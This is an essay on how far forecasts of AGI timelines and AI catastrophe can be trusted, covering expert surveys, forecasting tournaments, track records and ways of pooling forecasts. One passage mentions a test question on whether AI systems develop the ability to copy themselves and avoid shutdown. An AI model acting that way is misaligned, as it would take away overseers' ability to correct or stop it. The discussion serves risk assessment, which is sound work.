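Widening a range also raises the chance of an early arrival. The expert panel's median date for AGI was 24 years away, with quartiles at 13 and 39 years, assuming AGI arrives this century. A bell curve for the logarithm of the waiting time roughly fits these numbers. Combined with the experts' 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, this curve implies about a 1% chance of AGI within four years. Keeping the median but doubling the variance raises that chance to 5%, and quadrupling the variance raises it to 11%.

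So people who distrust the panel's precision should give higher probabilities than the panel's answers imply both to AGI by 2030 and to AGI after 2100. But if a forecaster expects AGI within a year or two, widening the range mostly adds later dates, because there is hardly any room for earlier ones.

### Where AI differs from the economy

Unlike recessions, AGI will arrive at most once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organization RAND, points out that there are therefore no resolved forecasts with which to judge anyone's calibration on AGI. It adds that competing groups have refined macroeconomic models for decades, while AGI forecasting has only a few influential models, whose results outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce. The review rates trends in computing power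 and investment as highly robust signals, and predictions of specific years as weak ones.

Expert timelines deserve less weight because of this, but so do the alternatives. If an economist's recession forecast is worthless, we can use the historical frequency of recessions instead. AGI has no historical frequency, so a poor expert forecast may still be the best one available.

Economists also find out quickly whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, drew on psychological research to list the conditions under which experts judge well. These include repeated tasks, prompt feedback, problems that can be split into parts, and agreement among experts about what they are looking at. Predicting when human-level AI would arrive met almost none of these conditions, which is a good reason to give timelines less weight. But feedback may matter less than the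 list suggests, because economists get plenty of it and their year-ahead recession forecasts are still nearly useless.

AI experts now get some feedback from benchmark forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala recommended this kind of practice, but Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short, precise questions doesn't guarantee good calibration on AGI.

Armstrong and Sotala also examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from the 1950s. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the predictions (34) put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, regardless of when they were made. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which counts against a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lives, just in time to save them.

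The study's best-known result, that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the result came from misreading a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, and some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed, and Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, blamed a misunderstanding between them about how he had coded the data.

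Sarma and colleagues nevertheless repeated the result ten years later. Language models wrote most of their review, and each co-author then checked every reference. Such a check can confirm that a paper contains a claim and still miss that its authors no longer believe it.

Armstrong then compared the groups properly, using an edited version of the data:

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
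|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but researchers who had chosen to work on AGI appear to have expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did, so a survey's result depends heavily on which experts it includes.

The fifteen predictions that had already failed by 2012 also do not show that today's experts are too optimistic. Human-level AI had not arrived by then, so every prediction with an earlier date had necessarily failed, while the later ones were still open. A prediction of "twenty years" made in 2010 comes due in 2030 and could still be right. Armstrong and Sotala's main recommendation, to greatly increase the uncertainty in any AI timeline, still holds despite the error and agrees with the economic evidence.

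Unlike the differences discussed so far, steady growth in AI ability is a reason to trust AI timelines more, because a trend can stay useful for prediction much longer than news about economic growth. But Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", which needs only more work and money, from progress by insight, which needs new ideas. People can predict grind fairly well, but insight is much harder to predict. The study's example was the Riemann hypothesis, since mathematicians seldom try to guess when someone will solve a major problem. A trend in computing power or benchmark scores is therefore good evidence about AGI only if AGI mostly requires more of the same work.

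The trend is even less useful for predicting a catastrophe. An estimate of extinction risk based on the deaths AI has caused so far would probably be tiny, as titotal argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, but it would reflect current AI rather than the future systems that people worry about.

AI timelines also deserve less weight when they don't define the milestone, because definitions are disputed. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers described by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Automation also requires companies to adopt the machines, but that hardly seems enough to explain a 69-year gap. Even when the definition stays the same, changes in wording can move answers by 10 to 15 years. Economists' disagreements about which version of GDP to use are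 minor by comparison.

Narrow definitions can also make forecast dates earlier. Forecasting websites need a checkable test, and a narrow test is usually easier to pass than the broad ability it represents. Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Dates from such websites are therefore probably too early for anyone using a broader definition.

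Finally, forecasts can change what happens. In economics, a central bank that expects high inflation will raise interest rates to prevent it. In AI, a prediction that AGI is close may attract money and talent that bring it closer. Sarma and colleagues compare this with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. The chip industry planned around it as a target, and Gordon Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling.

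Warnings of catastrophe can make the catastrophe less likely by prompting precautions. If it then doesn't happen, that is weaker evidence against the forecaster than an ordinary false alarm would be. A low risk estimate that assumes precautions is no reason to abandon them. Forecasts of catastrophic risk deserve more weight when they state which policies they assume.

### Two sets of catastrophe estimates

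In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts also disagreed widely with each other, with a quarter of them giving 12% or more and another quarter giving 0.25% or less. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, few participants changed their minds, although the organizers offered money for persuading others.

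These estimates may reflect more than what people know about AI. Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear war and biological risks, which suggests that their general outlook influenced their answers. About 42% of the tournament's experts, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in extinction risks.

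The format of a question can also affect the estimates. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. One of the Institute's employees thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, which is plausible, but the tournament didn't test it.

In April and May 2023, the Institute arranged a more structured debate between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The organizers chose the groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them exaggerates disagreement in general. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or world GDP below $1 trillion for at least a million years.

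After eight weeks, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the Forecasting Research Institute found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

Differences in AI timelines don't explain the disagreement about risk either. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave a fairly similar 30%. Even a perfect forecast of when AGI will arrive would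 therefore leave most of the disagreement about risk by 2100 in place.

The groups also started from different assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The skeptics' assumption resembles the economists' habit of expecting a normal year, which is usually right but fails in the years that matter most. The concerned group relied more on arguments with several steps, and an error in any step can ruin the conclusion.

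Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points on average.

People can allow for errors in their own reasoning even when they give a single probability for a yes-or-no question, which has no range to widen. If a skeptic thinks there is a 5% chance that the concerned group's 20% is right, her estimate should rise from 0.12% to about 1.1% (0.95 × 0.12 + 0.05 × 20). The same doubt lowers a concerned participant's estimate only from 20% to 19%. Very small probabilities therefore require much more confidence than moderate ones. But this reasoning would also raise the probability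 of any other disaster that somebody predicts, so the adjustment is justified only if there are good reasons for choosing 5%.

### Why nobody can grade them

Suppose we could observe many independent events like the arrival of advanced AI, and wanted to know whether 3% or 0.38% was the right probability of extinction. If p is right and q is the rival estimate, each event provides this much evidence for p on average:

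p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

If p = 3% is right and q = 0.38% is wrong, each event adds an average of 0.036 to the natural log of the likelihood ratio. Evidence of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20, or 3.0, so we would need about 83 events. If 0.38% is right, each event adds an average of only 0.019, and we would need about 160.

We will observe only one outcome, whether humanity survives to 2100. If it does, the evidence will favor the superforecasters over the experts by only 1.03 to 1 (0.9962 / 0.97). If it doesn't, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. The gap in the later debate was much wider, so 4 outcomes would be enough to tell the two forecasts apart if 20% is right, and 14 if 0.12% is right. Even so, survival to 2100 would favor the skeptics by only 1.25 to 1.

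Forecasters' records on other questions are an imperfect substitute for a record on AI questions. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains that a superforecaster's estimate of 17% is useful because her many earlier forecasts were well calibrated. But those forecasts were about ordinary questions, so they don't show that her method works for AI catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that we can't tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that we would need about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better.

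That calculation scores the two forecasters on different events, so luck in the choice of events outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels out, and about a hundred thousand questions are enough to detect the difference with either score. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand are enough. Testing whether someone exaggerates small risks is therefore laborious but possible.

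But a forecaster who passed such a test on earthquakes or bank failures might still be wrong about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces that aliens will land within a year. Her record on elections wouldn't make us believe her.

### Whether policy can do without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on these probabilities. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar events, by using a reliable theory, or by pointing to her own record. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to work out how the frequency falls with size. We have neither counts nor a theory for AI catastrophe, and the forecaster's record is of little help. Governments that restrict people's freedom also owe them an explanation, and a forecaster's intuition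 does not provide one.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI is extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Both effects are plausible. Their argument about the logarithmic score is weaker. It penalizes a forecast of zero so heavily when the event happens that they think uncertain forecasters will report the high end of their range. But as they concede in a footnote, a forecaster does best by reporting the mean. If she finds 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible, the mean is 2.8%. That is higher than three of the four values, but it doesn't exaggerate the risk and is the right number to use in a decision.

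The main reply is that a government that acts without a number still assumes one. Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of the risk, and the catastrophe would be 1,000 times as costly as the rule. The expected benefit exceeds the cost if

p × 0.1 × 1,000 > 1

which means a probability above 1%. If the government rejects the rule because it costs too much, it is acting as if the probability is below 1%, whether or not anyone has written that down. If the catastrophe would be 100,000 times as costly as the rule, the threshold falls to 0.01%. Both groups in the debate should then support the rule, since even the skeptics gave 0.12%. The dispute over probabilities matters for policies whose threshold falls between the two estimates, which may include very costly ones such as stopping AI development.

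Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. One of their readers asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The reader added that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI would increase it. This objection is fair. They can still argue that burdensome restrictions need better evidence than minor precautions, and many people would agree. But that argument is about the burden of proof, and it doesn't make a low probability more accurate. Their criticism of the experts' 3% estimate applies equally to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

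They do say that if we trust anyone's estimates, we should trust those of forecasting specialists, because trained forecasters have outperformed subject experts in past research. The tournament's first AI questions have since resolved, and the superforecasters did worse on them than the experts.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests keeping the probabilities but asking how much evidence supports them. He imagines a six-sided die on which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. One side in six is evidence for a star, two are evidence against it, and three are unknown. Someone who goes by the visible sides would put the chance of a star at 1/3, but that number doesn't show that half the die is unknown.

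Similarly, a 25% chance of catastrophe could reflect strong evidence on both sides or almost none on either. Lohn shows that the skeptics and the concerned group could in theory agree completely about the evidence for catastrophe. Their initial estimates would then differ 250-fold only because the skeptics saw much more evidence against it than the concerned group did. Their arguments suggest that they disagreed about both the evidence for catastrophe and the evidence against it.

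Lohn accepts that these quantities are as hard to verify as the probabilities, and a government choosing a policy would still have to combine them somehow. But it would be easy to ask experts separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. Their answers would show whether a low estimate rests on evidence of safety or only on a lack of evidence of danger.

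## Whether past accuracy shows whom to trust

Experts disagree widely about AI, and past accuracy can help us decide whom to trust only if accurate forecasters stay accurate. Economists' records are long enough to test this. They are of limited help in choosing which forecasters to follow, and more useful for identifying which to ignore.

Luck can hide skill for a long time. Suppose one forecaster is slightly better than another and comes closer to the outcome 55% of the time. After 20 forecasts, about as many as the average Philadelphia panelist has given, she has only a 59% chance of being ahead and a 25% chance of being behind. Otherwise they will be tied.

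### Reshuffling the forecasts

D’Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2010), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better Than Others?*, measured how much of the difference between forecasters luck could explain. They used forecasts of growth and inflation that 309 Philadelphia panelists made between 1968 and 2009. Panelists came and went, and some quarters were much harder to predict than others, so they measured each error against everyone else's:

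relative error = forecaster's squared error / panel's average squared error for the same quarter

A panelist's score is her average relative error. A score of 1 is typical, and lower is better.

They then simulated the scores that panelists would have received if all were equally able. For each quarter, they randomly reassigned the actual forecast errors among the panelists who took part, so each panelist received one error from every quarter in which she had forecast. They ran the simulation 1,000 times to estimate how good the best score and how bad the worst score would typically be through luck alone. The table covers the 176 panelists who gave at least ten forecasts, and the luck columns show the range of the middle 90% of simulated results.

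| Forecast of | Best panelist | Best by luck | Worst panelist | Worst by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, current quarter | 0.32 | 0.26 to 0.48 | 6.74 | 1.96 to 3.36 |
| Inflation, current quarter | 0.23 | 0.24 to 0.46 | 3.73 | 1.92 to 3.36 |
| Growth, one year ahead | 0.32 | 0.33 to 0.51 | 2.90 | 1.99 to 4.04 |

The best panelists were at most slightly better than luck would explain. The worst forecaster of current growth was far worse, with squared errors nearly seven times the panel's average. D'Agostino and colleagues suspect that some of the worst panelists did not take the survey very seriously. When they dropped the worst-scoring fifth and repeated the test, the best remaining panelists no longer stood out, and they concluded that most panelists were about equally able. But the repeated test is biased toward finding equal ability, because dropping people by score removes unlucky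 forecasters as well as bad ones and leaves the remaining scores closer together than chance would.

Meyler (2020), in *Forecast performance in the ECB SPF*, applied the method to the European Central Bank's survey for 1999 to 2018. Neither the best nor the worst forecasters stood out once Meyler allowed for overlap between forecasts. Year-ahead forecasts made every quarter cover overlapping periods, so one lucky guess can look like skill. Before this adjustment, some forecasters had seemed unusually good or bad. The consensus did best across all variables and forecast horizons.

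More recent studies have found real differences in skill. Hounyo and Lahiri (2023), in *Are Some Forecasters Really Better than Others?*, went back to the Philadelphia survey with a test that allows for overlapping forecasts and for shocks that hit all forecasters at once, and found convincing evidence that some panelists really are better. Rich and Tracy (2024), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, applied this test to the European survey and got the same result. They explain that Meyler may have missed the differences because he avoided overlap by comparing only surveys a year apart, which left at most about 20 rounds for each comparison. I think the newer studies are right that skill differs, but this doesn't make the best forecasters easy to find.

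### Why the best forecaster changes

Rich and Tracy also asked whether the same people stay on top when forecasting becomes harder. For each European panelist with at least 50 forecasts, they estimated

panelist's error = α + β × panel's average error

If panelists were interchangeable, α would be 0 and β would be 1 for everyone. A panelist with a negative α and a β above 1 is more accurate than her colleagues in calm periods and less accurate in turbulent ones. Rich and Tracy rejected interchangeability in 11 of 12 cases. But very few panelists were better than average in all conditions, and most were relatively good either in calm periods or in turbulent ones. In one pair of growth forecasters, for example, one was more accurate when the panel's average error was below 0.83 percentage points, and the other was more accurate when it was above. The panel's error was below that level about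 59% of the time, so someone who chose between them using a record from mostly calm years would have picked the less accurate forecaster for a crisis.

Some of this pattern is probably an artefact. In a regression like this, chance error that makes the estimate of β too high also tends to make the estimate of α too low, which moves panelists into the two groups that Rich and Tracy found. The warning still applies to AI, because people who predicted benchmark scores well while progress was steady have not shown that they would notice a break in the trend.

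Panelists who usually disagreed with the consensus were less accurate on average. This is evidence against the idea that outliers know something the others don't.

In *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?*, Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2020) tested whether any forecaster could beat the simple average of their peers. They used Bloomberg's monthly surveys of 14 American economic variables, with hundreds of forecasters and, in some tests, more than a thousand comparisons. With that many comparisons, many forecasters will look skilled by luck. If 1,000 forecasters were exactly as good as the average, about 50 would still appear better at the usual 5% significance level. After correcting for this, they found very little evidence that any individual beat the average, although many beat a simple statistical model.

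Forecasters may still differ in skill. Averaging cancels many individual errors, so even a forecaster who is better than each of her colleagues may be less accurate than their average. Whether unequal weights can improve on the simple average is a separate question.

### People who called it

Newspapers tend to celebrate a single correct prediction of something hardly anyone else expected. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue that such a success can be a sign of poor judgment. They support this with a mathematical model, two laboratory experiments and data from *The Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists.

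The analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts in that survey, six, also had the worst overall record. His forecasts of interest rates and inflation were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other forecasters, according to *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013). Another economist, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a Californian manufacturer that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

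The reason is a selection effect. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a few signals predict them often. Suppose a panel has 90 careful forecasters and 10 bold ones. The careful ones, like the economists' April consensus, predict 3% of recessions a year ahead and raise a false alarm in 1% of other years. The bold ones predict a recession every other year, whatever the evidence. When a recession comes, about 3 careful forecasters and 5 bold ones will have predicted it, so the bold ones are a tenth of the panel but about 65% of those who were right. Yet if recessions occur in 12% of years, the careful forecasters are right in 87% of years and the bold ones in only half.

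Looking for people who predicted two recessions makes this worse, because about 97% of them will be bold. The analyst with six correct calls also shows that repeated success isn't enough to judge a forecaster by, so we have to count the misses too.

Suppose instead that a forecaster predicts ten unrelated events, each of which the consensus gives a 10% chance. If the consensus is right about the odds, she has a 26% chance of at least two hits, so Denrell is right that two successful bold predictions are often a fluke. But her chance of at least five hits is only 0.16%. Even if a hundred people tried this, the chance that any of them would get at least five is only about 15%. Five hits would be good evidence that she knew something, even though half her predictions failed.

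AI forecasters rarely have a record of unrelated successes. Someone who has said since 2022 that AI would advance faster than expected may have been right many times because of one correct judgment about language models. That judgment deserves credit, but it doesn't show that the person can also tell when progress will slow down or whether advanced AI will be dangerous.

Rankings of AI forecasters have the same problem as Qu and colleagues' thousand comparisons. The survey for 2025 had 421 respondents but only about ten questions that could be graded, so some respondents would have ranked near the top by luck.

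### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offered a more direct test. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore gave no clear reason to favor either the participants with low estimates of catastrophic risk or those with high ones.

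Since superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall, neither group could point to a better record to settle their disagreement about AI.

With 169 participants, a true correlation of zero would usually produce a measured one between about −0.15 and 0.15. A very strong link between accuracy and risk estimates is therefore unlikely. A moderate one is still possible, because 38 questions measure skill poorly and random noise in the scores shrinks the measured correlation. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected skill, the measured correlation would be half the true one, so a measured 0.15 could mean a true correlation of 0.3.

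The questions also covered many subjects besides AI, and skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may not help much in judging AI. Accuracy on the AI questions alone could be more informative. The experts did better on those, but mostly because of one surprising outcome. Finally, the participants were all specialists or proven forecasters, so their skill varied less and any correlation would be harder to detect. The comparison group from the general public did far worse than either. As with the economists, the scores separated good forecasters from bad ones better than they ranked the good ones.

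### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now join such panels themselves. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots, as it calls AI forecasting systems. For each yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that actually occurred. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. That is as if they had given the correct outcome a probability of 50.13% whenever the bots gave it 50%. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points, equivalent to 61% against 50%.

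The summer result is a statistical tie (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so either team's true lead could be as much as 6 points. People still did somewhat better as individuals, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

In a separate comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On questions drawn from prediction markets and similar platforms, which often concern one-off events, one system ranked above the superforecasters' median for the first time. However, the superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, so the Institute has to estimate how they would do on newer ones.

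In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks the models are close to matching them, though he works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

Past accuracy predicts future accuracy better for bots than for economists. A team of all 274 bots scored 12 points below the professionals, so the ten-bot team's tie with them depended on choosing the right bots. Metaculus has chosen the ten by their results on questions that the professionals don't answer, so the bots' success carried over to different questions. Past accuracy is probably a better guide for bots because they vary more in quality and answer far more questions than economists do. The average Philadelphia panelist took five years to give 20 forecasts, while many bots answered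 nearly 300 questions in the first few months of 2026.

But a bot's record can go out of date within months, when its developer switches to a new model. Testing the new model on old questions doesn't solve this, because it may have learned the answers in training. Ten bots also don't amount to ten independent opinions. In a survey of bot makers that spring, the ten best-placed respondents all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5, so their bots could easily make the same mistake.

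### From months to decades

All of these comparisons use questions that resolve fairly soon, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. On such questions, forecasters do better by finding the latest news, reading the rules closely and assuming that most things will stay the same. Metaculus tells its bots to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice for questions about the next few months, but it could be badly wrong for questions about the next few decades.

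A forecaster's record can be a weaker guide to forecasts that look even slightly further ahead. Rich and Tracy compared panelists' accuracy in forecasting inflation over the coming year with their accuracy for the year after that. The correlation was 0.43 for single-number forecasts and 0.77 for probability distributions. Skill at judging uncertainty seems to carry over better than skill at predicting the right number, which is a reason to look at AI forecasters' ranges as well as their medians.

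Suppose we choose the top tenth of forecasters by their short-range records. If skill follows a bell curve, they will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on those records. If the correlation between short-range and longer-range accuracy is 0.43, we should expect them to be about 0.75 standard deviations above the mean at the longer range. If the correlation is 0.1, that advantage falls below 0.2 standard deviations, and choosing them helps very little.

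Nobody knows how closely accuracy over months correlates with accuracy over decades, because nobody has scored enough long-range forecasts. A good short-range record still shows that a forecaster is careful with evidence and probabilities, which helps in any forecast. The tournament's questions for 2030 will show whether the people who were most accurate over three years were also the most accurate over eight.

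## How to combine many forecasts into one distribution

If we can't use past accuracy to choose which AI expert to follow, we can instead combine all their forecasts. Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel. The statistician Francis Galton examined 787 guesses at the weight of an ox from a competition in 1906, and the middle guess was within nine pounds of the truth. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed research on the method since 1969 and concluded that a combined forecast is, on average, substantially more accurate than the forecasts that go into it.

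### Why 300 experts may be worth fewer than two

Errors cancel only to the extent that they differ. Suppose each of N experts has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. Adding up the variances and covariances gives the error variance of the average:

s² × (r + (1 − r) / N)

A larger panel shrinks the second term but not the first. If r is 0.6, the average of 300 experts has an error variance of 0.601 × s². Since 1 / 0.601 is about 1.7, that average is only as accurate as the average of about 1.7 independent experts. The table gives the equivalent number of independent experts for other panels.

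| Size of panel | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 300 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

Combining forecasts from ten experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 gives a better result than combining forecasts from 300 whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. Survey organizers should therefore care more about finding experts who use different methods than about finding more experts.

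For AGI dates, r is probably high, though nobody can calculate it without a series of outcomes. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) compares repeated forecasts by the same people. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier, whereas only one person did so in 2025. Forecasters can reasonably react alike to the same news, but if the news is misleading, averaging their forecasts won't remove the error they share. In economics, the errors of the IMF and the private consensus had a correlation above 0.9, so combining the two forecasts was barely better than using one.

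Weighting experts equally can also overweight one method. Suppose 90 experts extrapolate the same trend and give the same date, while 10 use a different method and agree on another date. If the two methods are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the average of all 100 forecasts has 82% of the error variance of either method alone. Weighting the two methods equally would reduce that to 50%.

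Winner-take-all contests encourage forecasters to exaggerate, which may help when their forecasts are combined. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Kenneth Lichtendahl and others, which found that exaggeration makes the simple average more accurate by making the forecasts more diverse.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

It seems wasteful to give a good forecaster no more weight than a poor one. In 1969 John Bates and Clive Granger worked out which weights give a combined forecast the smallest error variance. For two unbiased forecasters whose errors have variances v₁ and v₂ and covariance c, the best weight on the first is

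(v₂ − c) / (v₁ + v₂ − 2c)

and the second gets the rest. Suppose the first forecaster's typical error is 1 point, the second's is 1.2 points, and the correlation is 0.6. Then v₁ is 1, v₂ is 1.44 and c is 0.72, so the first forecaster should get a weight of 0.72. The combined forecast has an error variance of 0.92, compared with 0.97 for equal weights.

The weights can even be negative, as *Density Forecast Combination* (Hall and Mitchell, 2004) points out. If the second forecaster's typical error is 1.5 points and the correlation is 0.8, the best weights are 1.24 and −0.24. The second forecaster mostly makes the first one's mistakes on a larger scale, so subtracting some of her forecast removes part of the shared error. Few people would trust a survey that gave an expert a negative weight, and with good reason, because the weight depends heavily on an estimated correlation.

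Estimation is the main reason why clever weights disappoint. In the first example, a weight of w gives an error variance of

0.92 + (w − 0.72)²

An estimated weight therefore beats equal weights only if it is within 0.22 of the right one. An estimate from about 20 past forecasts will typically be off by about that much, so on average the whole gain from unequal weights disappears. This example also has only two forecasters, and so one correlation to estimate, whereas ten forecasters have 45 and 300 have 44,850.

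In practice, too, the simple average usually does at least as well as more sophisticated methods. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004. Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis attributed it in 2009 to the estimation error just described, which outweighs the gain from weighting when the best weights are close to equal. In 2013, Véronique Genre and colleagues tested a range of methods on the European Central Bank's survey, and few beat the simple average for growth or unemployment. According to Wang and colleagues, a more recent study disputes that estimating the weights causes the puzzle, but it also found that sophisticated weights gain little when the best weights are nearly equal.

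Unequal weights improve accuracy when there is enough data to estimate them. The M4 competition, a public forecasting contest, used 100,000 series, and the three best methods all learned from the whole collection. Yet a simple equal-weight average still came third on the yearly series. Wang and colleagues recommend the simple average when the track record is short or when conditions have changed since it was made. Both are true of AGI forecasts, which have no track record. The only well-supported adjustment is to drop clearly poor forecasters, who are easier to identify than the best ones.

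### Three ways to average a probability

Combining forecasts of a single probability also requires choosing an average. Suppose three experts put the chance of some event at 2%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 20.7% and the median is 10%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives 11.6%. It converts each probability to odds (1 to 49, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1), multiplies them, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability. The mean is the linear pool, and the geometric mean of odds is the logarithmic pool for a yes-or-no event, since it is equivalent to averaging log odds.

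The table shows what happens when one expert becomes more extreme.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 10%, 50% | 20.7% | 10% | 11.6% |
| 0.02%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 2.7% |
| 0%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 0% |
| 2%, 10%, 90% | 34.0% | 10% | 21.5% |

If the lowest forecast falls from 2% to 0.02%, the mean barely changes, although the second number implies a hundred times more confidence. The geometric mean falls by three quarters, which is right if the expert has the evidence to justify such confidence. But a single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else forecasts. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are.

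If we think that one of the three experts is right but have no idea which, the mean of their probabilities is the correct answer. The same is true for a single forecaster who is unsure which of several probabilities is right. This is the more natural assumption for AI risk, where the experts seem to disagree about how the world works rather than about a measurement. However, a few careless high answers can raise the mean a great deal.

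### When to make a pool more extreme

Both kinds of average can produce a probability that isn't extreme enough. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) illustrates this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Somebody draws one at random and flips it. Anyone who sees it land heads should put the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. Suppose two forecasters each see one flip of that coin land heads, and both say 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should still be 2/3. If they saw different flips, it should be 4/5, because each head doubles the odds. Any average gives 2/3 in both cases, and the forecasts alone don't show which case applies.

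The usual remedy is extremizing, which means moving the average further from where people started. In log odds,

combined = prior + a × (average − prior)

The prior is the log odds before anyone saw evidence, and a is 1 when the forecasters share all their evidence. For the two different flips, a is 2. Even when the evidence is separate, the right value of a depends on the details of the problem. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) uses a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two experts each see a different flip land heads, and each puts the chance of another head at 2/3. Their combined evidence supports only 3/4, which makes a about 1.6.

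There is good evidence that extremizing works on ordinary questions. Satopää and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which it improved forecasts of international events, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls a logarithmic pool followed by extremizing one of the best methods available. But *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) adds that the right amount depends on how different the forecasters' sources are. Forecasts from close collaborators need very little. AI experts work in different places but read many of the same papers and benchmark results, so they are more like close collaborators than like forecasters with independent evidence.

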